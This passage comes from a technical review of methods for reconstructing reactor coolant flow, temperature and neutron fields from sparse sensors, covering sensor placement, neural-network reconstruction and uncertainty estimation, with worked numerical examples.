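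| Flow and sensors | Distance to nearest sensor, in decorrelation lengths | Modes | Error floor | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder wake, sensors throughout | 0.95–1.3 | 20 | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| Cylinder wake, 128 positions on the surface | 13–19 | 20 | 4.8% | 7,700 |
| Two-dimensional turbulence | 0.40 | 160 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Three-dimensional turbulence | below 0.05 | 80 | 65% | 12 |

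Gappy POD should do well on the wake when sensors are spread through it, and interpolation should do well on the three-dimensional turbulence, where the sensors are close together. The benchmark's scores are consistent with both expectations. Neural networks could improve more on these baselines in the other two cases.

The error floor has to be calculated on fields outside the training set. In the three-dimensional case, 80 modes captured 95.5% of the variance in the training fields but left an error of 65% in a new region of the same flow.

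The surface sensors fail because they all sit in nearly the same place relative to the wake. Measuring at all 360 cells next to the cylinder did not improve the condition number. Most of the networks still did much better than gappy POD with these sensors, probably because the amplitudes in a regular wake are not independent. Suppose every training flow in the four-point example obeyed a₂ = a₁²/25. Sensors at points 1 and 3 give a₁ + a₂ = 14, and the only positive solution is a₁ = 10 and a₂ = 4, which is correct. A network can learn this curve, whereas a linear method can only approximate it with a straight line. But if a change in the plant made the true amplitudes 12 and 2, the sensors would still read 7, and the network would still output 10 and 4.

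### Choosing sensor positions

Good sensor positions make HΦ well conditioned. Trying every layout is rarely possible, since there are 480,700 ways to place even 7 sensors at 25 locations, so engineers pick positions one at a time. They commonly aim to maximise the determinant of (HΦ)ᵀ(HΦ), which minimises the volume of the uncertainty region around the amplitudes. Statisticians call this D-optimal design.

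The standard shortcut for choosing sensor locations is QR factorization with column pivoting. Each candidate location has a vector containing the values of the modes there. The algorithm picks the location with the longest vector, subtracts from every other vector the part that points in the same direction, and repeats. In the four-point example, points 1 and 3 have the vector (½, ½) and points 2 and 4 have (½, −½). All four vectors are equally long, so the algorithm can start with any of them. If it starts with point 1, the subtraction reduces the vector for point 3 to zero and leaves those for points 2 and 4 unchanged, so the next sensor goes to point 2 or 4. Karnik and colleagues compared the method with every possible layout of 7 sensors at 25 locations in a randomly generated system, and it beat 99.74% of them. *PySensors 2.0* (2025) describes a free Python package that does these calculations.

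The best sensor positions depend on which quantity the engineer wants to reconstruct. *Data-driven modeling for flow reconstruction from sparse temperature measurements* warns that thermometer positions chosen to reconstruct temperature are not optimal for inferring velocity. This matters in a reactor core, where thermocouples measure temperature and the flow has to be inferred.

### When large regions are closed to sensors

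The algorithm keeps sensors out of a region by setting the lengths of the vectors there to zero, so it never selects them. The resulting loss of accuracy varies widely.

Karnik and colleagues tested this on a capsule built at Idaho National Laboratory, in which an electric heater stands in for a nuclear fuel rod. They simulated 49 combinations of heater power and surface temperature and chose positions for five thermocouples. The best layout put three of them beside the heater, where there is no room. Moving them away raised the relative error only from 0.168% to 0.174%, while random positions gave about 25%. When the heater power changed over time, keeping the thermocouples away from the heater raised the error from about 1.0% to 2.0%.

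The restriction mattered far more in TALL-3D, a test loop in Stockholm filled with molten lead and bismuth. The metal is opaque, so cameras can't track the flow, and an attempt to measure velocity with ultrasound failed. In *Data-driven optimization of sparse sensor placement in thermal hydraulic experiments*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations with different physical properties and operating conditions, and found that 24 modes captured 99.9% of the temperature variance. The best 24 sensor positions clustered along the central axis, where thermocouples would disturb the jet of metal entering the vessel. Excluding the axis and the other inaccessible areas raised the mean squared error about a hundredfold, and so the root-mean-square error roughly tenfold.

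Most of that loss came from a few modes that the remaining sensors measured poorly. The most important was the second mode, the pattern that appears when the pump drives the flow. It is strongest along the axis and hard to detect from the outer parts of the vessel. In the capsule, by contrast, two modes accounted for about 99% of the variation, and sensors away from the heater could still detect them. The size of the closed region is therefore a poor guide to the loss, so the engineer has to calculate the condition number using only the positions that remain open.

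Even with the restrictions in place, 24 optimized thermocouples in TALL-3D performed about as well as the 44 that experts had positioned by hand. The test added random noise to the readings, but Wang and colleagues note that real thermocouples also have fixed offsets of 0.1 to 2 kelvin, which calibration can reduce. Averaging over time doesn't remove an offset, so a design that tolerates random noise may still need careful calibration.

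Operating reactors allow even less choice of where to put sensors. In the Pavia reactor, Riva and colleagues could put them only in certain channels. The temperature field was less certain with readings from the channel beside a control rod than with those from another channel, because the rod absorbs neutrons and lowers the power around it. The overall reconstruction was good from either channel.

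### Choosing positions for a network

A sensor layout that suits gappy POD may not suit a neural network. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Field Reconstruction with Sensor Placement Policy Learning*, trained a network to reconstruct simulated turbulent flow around spheres and other shapes from sensors on the boundary. For spheres, placing sensors at 10% of the mesh points by QR pivoting or D-optimal design gave more than twice the mean squared error of spacing them evenly. They attribute this to the network being more accurate with some layouts than others.

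In *Christoffel-DPS*, Rowbottom, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) criticise the classical criteria more generally for assuming linear reconstruction and normally distributed fields. *Christoffel-DPS* instead scores a location by how much any two plausible fields can differ there, after scaling all differences to the same overall size. A location where every plausible field has nearly the same value gets a low score.

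Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose sensor positions. One network proposes positions, another reconstructs the flow, and the first is rewarded more for smaller reconstruction errors. After two million training steps, the proposed layouts gave about 15% lower mean squared error than evenly spaced sensors, equivalent to about 8% lower root-mean-square error.

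That gain is modest, and a plant could not use the method as it stands. The network that proposes the sensor positions takes the complete flow field as input, which is what the sensors are meant to help reconstruct. Engineers would have to choose one layout from simulations and keep it as the flow changed. Evenly spaced sensors and the layout from QR pivoting are therefore both sensible baselines for sensor placement.

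## Training a neural network to fill in the missing regions

Gappy POD and linear stochastic estimation multiply the readings by fixed numbers and add up the results. A neural network can also learn nonlinear relationships, such as the one between the two amplitudes in the four-point example. Engineers train it on simulated flows, where they know the values that real sensors would miss. Many of these networks return a single field for each set of readings. They differ mainly in how they take in the readings and how much of the sensors' history they use.

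### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, an engineer takes a CFD field, keeps the values at the sensor positions, hides the rest and has the network estimate the whole field. The engineer can make many examples from one field by hiding different parts each time, but they all show the same flow, so they can't replace additional simulations.

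The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* uses the mean squared error, a common choice:

L(θ) = (1/NPm) Σ (û − u)²

Here θ stands for the weights, and the sum runs over N training fields, P points and m quantities. An algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. The engineer stops when the error on cases kept out of training no longer falls.

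Squared errors in pressure (in pascals) and velocity (in metres per second) can't be added together without scaling. In a pressurized-water reactor, a 0.1% pressure error is about 15,000 pascals, and its square would be far larger than that of any error in a velocity of 5 metres per second. Researchers usually rescale each quantity, for example so that it runs from −1 to 1 over the training data.

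### Turning scattered readings into a grid

A convolutional network needs a complete grid as input. The simplest way to supply one is to put each sensor reading in its cell and zeros everywhere else. A zero could then mean that the velocity is zero or that the cell has no sensor, so engineers usually add a second grid, called a mask, with a 1 at every sensor and a 0 elsewhere.

Each layer of the network replaces the value in a cell with a weighted sum of the values around it:

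q′(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ h(p, c) q(i + p, j + c))

The weights h and the constant b are the same everywhere on the grid. If the sum covers a 3 by 3 block, each layer carries information one cell further, so ten layers carry it ten cells. With ten layers, a point more than ten cells from every sensor receives only zeros. Designers can extend the reach by using larger blocks or shrinking the grid between layers.

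Voronoi tessellation avoids the empty cells by giving every cell the value of its nearest sensor. Fukami and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *Global field reconstruction from sparse sensors with Voronoi tessellation-assisted deep learning* (2021). If a row of six cells has sensors in the second and fifth, which read 70 and 90, the first three cells are assigned 70 and the last three 90.

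| Input | Values in the six cells |
|---|---|
| Readings with zeros | 0, 70, 0, 0, 90, 0 |
| Mask | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Voronoi grid | 70, 70, 70, 90, 90, 90 |

The Voronoi grid is the crudest interpolation from the previous section, so the network only has to learn to correct it. *Deep Learning Improvements for Sparse Spatial Field Reconstruction* (2024) describes also feeding in the mask, which marks where the actual readings are. If a sensor moves or fails, the engineer redraws the cells and uses the same network. A network that takes the readings as a fixed list can't adapt this way, which is why *Deep Operator Learning for High-Fidelity Fluid Flow Field Reconstruction* (2024) also uses Voronoi cells.

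In *Reactor field reconstruction from sparse and movable sensors*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method to neutrons, rather than coolant, in a reactor core. They were concerned that ageing reactors vibrate more, which can shift the detectors inside the core. They computed 10,000 neutron fields for a standard two-dimensional test core, varying its material properties by up to 20%. They used 81 detectors, one per fuel assembly, each at a random position in a small square around the assembly's centre. The table gives the errors for slow neutrons, averaged over the test cases. The maximum error is a percentage of the highest value in the field.

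| Detector positions and noise | Relative L2 error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 cm wide, no noise | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Square 5 cm wide, no noise | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| Square 5 cm wide, 1% noise | 4.9% | 29.6% |
| Square 5 cm wide, 5% noise | 6.2% | 31.6% |

The network performed well with movement but much less well with noise. Gong and colleagues call the 30% maximum error unsatisfactory, and they don't explain why the first 1% of noise caused most of the increase in error. Adding noise to the training readings would be an obvious thing to try. The Voronoi cells also depend on each detector's position, which the simulation supplied but a plant would have to measure.

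Other networks that work on grids can use the same input. *A Comprehensive Deep Learning–Based Approach to Field Reconstruction in Reactor Cores* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined Voronoi cells with seven types of network and tested them on the same core.

### Networks that take the readings directly

Attention works without a grid. The network turns each reading and its position into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and turns the point where it needs an estimate into a query q. It then gives each sensor a weight:

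αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the keys. Later layers convert the weighted sum Σαᵢvᵢ into an estimate. If q·k/√d is 2 for one sensor and 0 for another, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Inverse-distance weighting also averages over sensors, but there the weights depend only on distance. Attention learns them from the training flows, so a distant sensor upstream can count for more than a close one behind a wall.

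The sum can have any number of terms in any order, so sensors can be moved, lost or added. The Senseiver, a 2023 network, uses attention first to condense all the readings into a fixed-size summary and then to query that summary at each point, which saves computation on large fields. A network can accept a new sensor layout and still be inaccurate with it, so the training data should include a variety of layouts.

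A DeepONet divides the work between two networks. The branch turns the readings y into the numbers b₁, b₂ and so on, and the trunk turns a position x into the same quantity of numbers, t₁, t₂ and so on. The estimate is

û(x) = Σⱼ bⱼ(y) tⱼ(x) + β

where β is a learned constant. This resembles gappy POD, with the trunk supplying the patterns and the branch their amplitudes. But training chooses the patterns, and the amplitudes can depend on the readings in a nonlinear way. The trunk accepts any position, including points between those of the training mesh, although accuracy there has to be tested.

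The usual branch requires the same sensors in the same order. Kobayashi and colleagues tried to add a thirteenth neutron monitor to their trained network for radiation maps. They adjusted some weights using 7 to 30 days of data, and the error rose by 8–12% of its previous value. The new monitor had no measurable effect on the maps. Retraining with the monitor's full history might have worked better, but they did not test it.

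When sensors measure different things, a designer can give each type of measurement its own branch and multiply the branches' outputs. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* does this for heating profiles and inlet conditions. Using separate branches doesn't always help, though. Kobayashi and colleagues got errors roughly ten times as large with a branch for each of the twelve original monitors as with one shared branch, but they trained each version only once.

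A Fourier neural operator goes back to the grid. Each layer splits the grid values q into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights, drops the shortest and converts the result back:

q′ = σ(Wq + F⁻¹(R·F(q)))

F is the Fourier transform, R and W are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A single layer connects every point to every other, which would take a convolutional network many layers. Scattered readings must first be interpolated onto a grid, but this doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In an ocean test in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, a Fourier neural operator with interpolated readings had an average error of 4.4%, compared with 4.2% for the study's own network, which took the readings directly.

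### The shallow recurrent decoder

A recurrent network also uses earlier readings. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), keeps a memory c and updates it at each time step t:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The network calculates f, i, o and g from the latest reading and its previous output hₜ₋₁. The entries of f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. f controls how much of the old memory stays, i controls how much of the new information g enters, and o controls how much of the memory goes into the output. In the convolutional LSTM that Burnett and colleagues used for forecasting, the memory is a grid and the network does these calculations with convolutions, so the network needs a complete grid at every time step.

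The shallow recurrent decoder (SHRED) needs only a few sensors, typically three. Riva and colleagues used it for the Pavia reactor in these steps:

1. Simulate a change in the reactor's state and compute POD modes from the results. Store each field uₖ as a short list of amplitudes, aₖ = Φᵀuₖ, where the columns of Φ are the modes.
2. For each time step k, collect the latest readings and those from the previous L steps. About 30 steps usually work well. Near the start, where there are too few earlier readings, fill the gap with padding.
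3. Feed the sequence into an LSTM with two layers of 64 units, which condenses it into 64 numbers.
4. Feed these into the decoder, an ordinary network with hidden layers of 350 and 400 units, which estimates the amplitudes âₖ.
5. Compute the field, ûₖ = Φâₖ.

Training minimises the squared error of the amplitudes:

J = Σₖ ‖Φᵀuₖ − âₖ‖²

Because of the compression, the network has only about 220,000 weights with ten modes. If the decoder had to produce a field of 100,000 values directly, its last layer alone would need 40 million. Training takes minutes on a laptop. The amplitudes can cover several quantities at once, so the network can estimate velocity and pressure from temperature readings if the simulation links them. When there are more than three sensors, Riva and colleagues recommend training several networks on different groups of sensors and averaging their outputs.

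The output is always a mixture of the stored modes, so the error floor from the previous section still applies. In turbulent flow, the discarded modes often contain the small eddies.

Riva and colleagues describe SHRED as agnostic to sensor positions, provided that the readings contain enough information. Sensor positions can still matter, because they can affect whether the readings meet that condition.

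### When a history can replace missing sensors

The four-point example shows how a history helps. A sensor at point 1 reads half the sum of the two amplitudes, (a₁ + a₂)/2, so one reading can't separate them. Suppose that in this flow the first amplitude stays constant and the second halves every second. The sensor reads 7 now and 6 a second later:

(a₁ + a₂)/2 = 7

(a₁ + a₂/2)/2 = 6

The difference is a₂/4 = 1, so a₂ was 4 and a₁ was 10. One sensor was enough to find both values because the patterns change at different rates.

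If both amplitudes halved every second, the readings would be 7 and 3.5. The second equation would repeat the first, so a longer history would not help. A steady flow has the same problem because every reading is the same. If the second amplitude fell by only 2% a second, the readings could still separate the patterns in principle, but an error of 0.1 in one reading would change a₂ by 10.

The network also has to learn the right rates of change. If the second amplitude in the plant fell by a quarter each second, the readings would be 7 and 6.5. A network trained on flows in which that amplitude halves each second would return amplitudes of 12 and 2 instead of 10 and 4, and its answer would fit both readings exactly. A pump speed or coolant temperature that differs from the training conditions could cause this kind of error.

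In *Robust state estimation from partial out-core measurements with Shallow Recurrent Decoder*, Riva, Introini and colleagues (2025) base the general argument on a theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981. For almost any deterministic system whose long-term behaviour has d dimensions, 2d + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to identify the state. The theorem assumes exact readings, and d can be very large in turbulent flow. Riva and colleagues also note that SHRED's sensors carry no information about a region statistically independent of the one they measure, and that the method's rigorous justification covers only linear equations, whereas the equations of fluid motion are nonlinear.

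Kobayashi and colleagues tested their networks on real weather data, using readings from 30 Swiss stations to estimate the temperature at 40 others. When the readings came from barometers, adding a 24-hour history reduced the error from 2.04 to 1.90 °C. This difference shrank to 0.05 °C when the networks also received the date and time of day. When the readings came from thermometers, the history increased the error from 1.63 to 1.84 °C, probably because the current temperatures already contained most of the useful information. Engineers should therefore compare any recurrent network with the same network given only the latest reading.

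### Why squared error returns an average

Suppose the readings leave two possibilities for a hidden assembly flow, 0.8 or 1.2 times the average, and both are equally common in the training data. If the network answers c, its expected squared error is

½(c − 0.8)² + ½(c − 1.2)² = (c − 1)² + 0.04

If the missing value is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is 1.0, even though that flow never occurs. Answering 0.8 every time would be exactly right in half the cases, but it would double the expected squared error from 0.04 to 0.08. For any set of possible flows, the answer that minimizes expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is given the readings. More training only brings the network closer to this average.

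Averaging makes local changes in flow look smaller than they are. In the Callaway plant, the vortex moved between quarters of the core. If such a vortex reduces the flow in one quarter by 8% and the sensors can't show which quarter, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is a 2% reduction in all four. The total is right, but the lowest flow in the estimate is 98% of normal when the real one is 92%. The estimate would therefore overstate a safety margin that depends on the assembly with the least water.

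Quantities calculated from the flow can also be wrong. Friction rises roughly with the square of the flow, so its average over the two possible flows is (0.8² + 1.2²)/2 = 1.04. Squaring the network's answer gives 1.00, about 4% too low.

Fine turbulence is the hardest part of the flow to reconstruct because a few sensors can rarely locate small eddies. Even an ideal network leaves them out and returns a smoother field. If its error is 60% of the error from guessing the average field, its output has only 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the true variance. A reconstruction may therefore look smooth because the sensors missed the eddies, and the real flow may be much rougher.

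A network can smooth the flow even when there is no ambiguity. In one test in *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems*, the motion of a lid drives the flow in a closed cavity and fully determines it, yet the network still slightly weakened the finest scales. Turbulence also tends to be hard to predict. In *Virtual Sensing-Enabled Digital Twin Framework for Real-Time Monitoring of Nuclear Systems* (2024), a DeepONet had a relative error of 10.58% for turbulence, the highest of the quantities it predicted. A larger network or more training data may reduce these errors but can't resolve ambiguity, which requires better sensors or a network that produces several possible fields.

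### Adding physics to the training

An engineer can add a penalty to the loss for breaking a physical law. For the mass balance ∇·v = 0, a common choice is

L = L_data + λ⟨(∇·v̂)²⟩

where L_data is the squared error, v̂ the estimated velocity and the angle brackets an average over the field. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If it is too small, the penalty does little, and if it is too large, the network may fit the data poorly. The penalty acts only during training, so nothing forces a later estimate to obey the law.

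The mass-balance penalty may add little when training data are plentiful. The prediction that minimizes squared error is an average of the possible flows, and an average of flows that conserve mass also conserves mass. In the cavity test, the network's loss had no physics term, but its velocities departed from mass balance by almost the same amount as the simulation's.

The momentum equation, by contrast, multiplies velocities together, so the average of two valid flows generally violates it, as the friction example showed. A momentum penalty therefore conflicts with the squared error whenever the readings are ambiguous, and the network learns a compromise between them. The penalty must also use the same turbulence model and nearly the same mesh as the training simulations. Otherwise it would penalize even the correct field.

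In *Application of a Physics-Informed Convolutional Neural Network for Monitoring the Temperature Fields*, Coppo Leite, Merzari and colleagues (2025) used physics in training a network to estimate temperatures inside a fuel assembly of a gas-cooled reactor from simulated sensors in only a few of its cooling channels. The network also detected a blockage in a channel without sensors, which suggests it had learned how heat spreads between channels. In a simpler test with one heated channel, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of a basic network trained only on data. But the basic network also lacked convolutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the physics.

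A hard constraint builds a physical law into the network so that every output obeys it. For mass balance, the network can output an auxiliary field A, and the code then computes the velocity as v̂ = ∇×A. The divergence of a curl is always zero, so this velocity conserves mass whatever A is. On a mesh, this holds exactly only if the code uses matching formulas for the curl and the divergence.

### Matching a known total

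Plants measure the flow in each coolant loop, so engineers know the total through the core better than the flow in any one assembly. They can force the estimates to match it. If the n hidden flows must add up to Q, the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, gives each one an equal share of the difference:

ûᵢ′ = ûᵢ + (Q − Σⱼûⱼ)/n

Suppose four hidden assemblies carry 352 kilograms per second in total, but the network's estimates add up to 340. Each estimate then rises by 3 kilograms per second to make up the difference.

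| Assembly | True flow (kg/s) | Network | After correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 88 | 91 | +8 | +11 |
| B | 100 | 92 | 95 | −8 | −5 |
| C | 84 | 79 | 82 | −5 | −2 |
| D | 88 | 81 | 84 | −7 | −4 |
| Total | 352 | 340 | 352 | −12 | 0 |

The total is now exact, and the root-mean-square error has fallen from 7.1 to 6.4. If Q is correct, this correction can never increase the root-mean-square error. But it made the estimate worse for assembly A, which has the least water. The network had already overestimated the flow in A, and the correction raised that estimate further because its estimates for the other three were too low.

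Many other distributions have the same total, as in the earlier example with three assemblies. Matching the total is therefore a useful check for gross errors but weak evidence that the values for individual assemblies are correct. Any error in Q also carries over into the corrected values.

Dividing the difference unequally could help if the engineer knew which estimates were least reliable. In this example, giving assembly A a larger share because its flow is hard to predict would make the estimates worse. To improve the distribution, the engineer needs information that distinguishes the assemblies, such as each assembly's outlet temperature combined with its power.

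### Virtual sensing in a microreactor heat exchanger

Virtual sensing means calculating a quantity where no instrument can be placed. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on a type of compact heat exchanger intended for microreactors (very small nuclear reactors). The exchanger is a dimpled tube 0.8 metres long and 22 millimetres wide, with a wavy metal tape inside that stirs the flow. The network estimates the flow speed at 3,977 points in a cross-section near the outlet.

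Kobayashi and colleagues randomly split 1,546 CFD simulations into 1,236 for training, 155 for deciding when to stop training and 155 for testing. They trained the network three times from different starting weights. The relative L2 errors were 0.63%, 0.71% and 2.79%, so a single run could have given an error four times as large as the best one. The worst run stopped after 70 passes through the training data, while the other two ran for the full 500.

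Other networks have reached similar errors on the same simulations. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* reports an average error of 0.95% across pressure and three velocity components on 310 test cases. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* reports 0.72% for a network first trained on other problems and 0.50% for one trained only on the exchanger.

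The task is easier than these figures suggest because the network's 102 inputs depend on only three numbers: the strength of the heating, the inlet temperature and the inlet velocity. The heating profile accounts for 100 of the inputs, but its shape never changes. Each of the three numbers stays within 10% of its normal value. The 1,236 training cases cover this range about as densely as a grid with 11 values of each number, so a typical test case differs from its nearest training cases by only a percent or two in each input.

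Kobayashi and colleagues did not compare the network with any other method on this task. If the speed at every point rose in proportion to the inlet velocity, always predicting the average field would give an error of roughly 5%, and scaling that field by the inlet velocity would give an error close to zero. Heating and turbulence make the real flow more complicated, but a scaled average is the first baseline to try. Two of the three alternative networks in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* had errors of about 16% on this exchanger, so they may have done worse than a fixed average field, though the study did not tune them for the task.

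The same study ran 50 extra simulations with the three inputs about 15% outside their training ranges. The average error rose from 0.95% to 1.75%, and the worst case reached 3.8%. The loss of accuracy was gradual, but the geometry, the CFD program and the turbulence model were the same as in training.

The errors were largest near the metal insert, where the velocity changes most sharply. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) found the same pattern with a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring points of an irregular mesh. The network's errors were concentrated where the insert meets the tube and along the dimpled wall.

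None of these networks received a reading from inside the exchanger, so they are forward surrogates with no way to detect a blockage there.

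## Putting an uncertainty on the reconstruction

The networks in the previous section return one field for each set of readings, with no indication of how wrong it may be. An estimate of 84 kilograms per second for an assembly is nearly useless if the likely error is 30 kilograms per second rather than 1. To estimate the error, engineers can generate several fields from the same readings and look at how much they differ. They can also measure the errors on held-out simulations and assume that new errors will be about as large.

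A surrogate adds its own errors to those of the simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) traces the surrogate's errors to noisy or sparse training data, cases outside the training range, an unsuitable network and randomness in training. It notes that most nuclear studies that use a surrogate to calculate a simulation's uncertainty ignore the surrogate's own uncertainty. Reconstruction has a further source of error, because several flow fields can fit the same readings.

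### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The engineer gives them all the same readings, then uses the average of their outputs as the estimate and the standard deviation as the spread. Starting weights can matter a lot, as the three training runs on the heat exchanger showed.

This spread can miss ambiguity completely. In the earlier example, a hidden assembly flow was equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 times the average. Ten networks trained on squared error would all predict about 1.0, so their spread would be close to zero even though every prediction would be off by about 0.2.

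A deep ensemble fixes part of this. Each network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every value, and training minimises

L = ln σ + (u − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error. In the example, the best answer is μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.2. The engineer then combines the networks:

total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

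The first part is the scatter that remains once the readings are known, and the second is the spread between the networks' predictions. The total is now the right size, but a normal distribution centred on 1.0 still makes a flow of 1.0, which never occurs, the most likely value.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than an ensemble because it needs only one network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units for each prediction and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on neutron measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Both followed the measurements closely, but the ensemble's 95% bands were narrower than dropout's. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may understate the uncertainty where the data vary most. But in an artificial test with a known answer, the ensemble's bands were close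 to the correct width everywhere, while the dropout bands stayed almost the same width across the range.

### Generative models

A generative model takes random numbers as well as readings, and each new set of random numbers gives another possible field. In *Generative Reconstruction of Full-Field Sensor States for Safety-Critical Digital Twins*, Nabila, Lin and Radaideh use several such models to fill in missing thermocouple readings from a reactor test facility.

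One of them is the conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. During training, the encoder receives the true field and the readings and compresses them into a few numbers, each with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The code draws a random value z from that distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the field from z and the readings. The loss is

L = ‖u − û‖² + β Σ ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1)

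The second term pulls each distribution towards a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The encoder can't run in a plant because it needs the true field, so the engineer draws z from the standard normal distribution and runs only the decoder. For the Callaway vortex, z might represent the quarter of the core that the vortex occupies. If β is too large, z carries no information and the decoder returns the average again.

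A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training uses the following steps:

1. Take a simulated field u₀ and its readings y.
2. Choose a random noise level k and mix the field with random noise ε: uₖ = √aₖ u₀ + √(1 − aₖ) ε. The number aₖ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest.
3. Train the network to estimate ε from uₖ, k and y by minimising the squared error.

Generating a field reverses the process:

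1. Start with pure noise at the highest level.
2. Use the network to estimate the noise, ε̂, and calculate the clean field this implies: û₀ = (uₖ − √(1 − aₖ) ε̂)/√aₖ.
3. Mix that field with slightly less noise: uₖ₋₁ = √aₖ₋₁ û₀ + √(1 − aₖ₋₁) ε̂.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no noise remains.

Some versions also add fresh noise at each step.

Flow matching replaces the noise levels with a straight line from noise to field. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Reconstruction by Direct Measurement-to-Field Generation in Function Space*, define the points on the line as

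X = (1 − τ)U₀ + τU₁

where U₀ is random noise, U₁ a simulated field and τ runs from 0 to 1. The network receives X, τ and the readings, and learns to predict the displacement U₁ − U₀. To generate a field, the engineer draws new noise and follows the predicted displacement from τ = 0 to τ = 1 in small steps.

These networks also train on squared error, but they avoid returning an average by building each draw in several steps. In the example with flows of 0.8 and 1.2, the first prediction points towards the average, 1.0. As τ increases, the partly finished value becomes more compatible with one flow than the other, and later predictions point towards that one. With ideal training, a starting value above zero ends at 1.2 and one below zero ends at 0.8. If the engineer took the whole path in a single step, every draw would end at 1.0. Tricard and colleagues found that more steps improved the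 ensembles but took more computing.

The methods above give the network the sensor readings during training. With guidance, the engineer instead trains a diffusion model on complete fields without readings, then adjusts each denoising step to reduce the mismatch with the readings, ‖y − Hû₀‖². This allows a new sensor layout without retraining, but the network never learns how readings relate to the unmeasured parts of the field.

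Engineers should calculate safety quantities separately for each draw. In the Callaway example, every good draw has the correct lowest flow, 92% of normal, but averaging the draws first would again give the misleading 98%.

### Errors that the spread leaves out

| Method | What the spread measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Differences between training runs | Several flows that fit the same readings |
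| Deep ensemble | Differences between runs and unexplained scatter | Which distinct flows are possible |
| Generative model | Variety among training flows that fit the readings | Differences between training runs |

None of these spreads includes the error of the training simulation. Networks trained on the Fluent simulations of the APR1000 could agree with each other to within 1% and still put the lowest assembly flow at about half the average, whereas the scale model gave 0.88 of the average. Adding simulations from other programs and turbulence models would widen the spread, but the spread would still leave out any error that all the simulations share.

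### Coverage, spread and score

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's uncertainty band. If a 90% band contains only 70% of them, it is too narrow.

The spread-to-error ratio is the root-mean-square standard deviation of the ensemble members divided by the root-mean-square error of their average, calculated over many points. A ratio well below 1 means the ensemble is overconfident.

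The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines accuracy and spread in one number, and lower is better. For K members s₁ to s_K and a true value u, Tricard and colleagues calculate it as

CRPS = (1/K) Σₖ |sₖ − u| − [1/(2K(K − 1))] Σₖ Σₗ |sₖ − sₗ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the true value, and the second is half the average distance between members. Suppose the true flow is 86 kilograms per second and three ensembles each have a mean of 83.

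| Members (kg/s) | Spread ÷ error | Distance to true value | Half the distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82, 83, 83, 84 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 78, 82, 84, 88 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 60, 70, 96, 106 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 13.7 | 4.3 |

The second ensemble scores best. The CRPS of a single answer is its absolute error, so a single answer of 83 would score 3.0, better than the very wide ensemble.

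Calibration targets are lower for small ensembles. If the true value behaves like one more draw from an ensemble of eight, it falls between the lowest and highest members only seven times in nine. Tricard and colleagues therefore expect a well-calibrated ensemble of eight to have a coverage of about 0.72 for a nominal 90% band and a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.94. Most of the ensembles in their benchmark were too narrow.

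An uncertainty band can have good average coverage and still fail in one region. If a core model has ten layers of equal size, a band that always contains the true flow in the upper nine but never in the bottom one has 90% coverage overall. Burnett and colleagues' network had its largest errors in the bottom layer, so engineers should calculate that layer's coverage separately.

### Split conformal prediction

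Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out cases into a band with a known coverage. The split version works like this for the flow through one assembly:

1. Train the network and keep 99 simulated cases out of training.
2. Run the network on those cases and record the absolute error in each.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 kilograms per second.
4. For a new case, report the estimate plus or minus 4.

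If the new case resembles the 99 held-out cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. For n held-out cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the engineer ranks the held-out errors from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works with any network and any distribution of errors.

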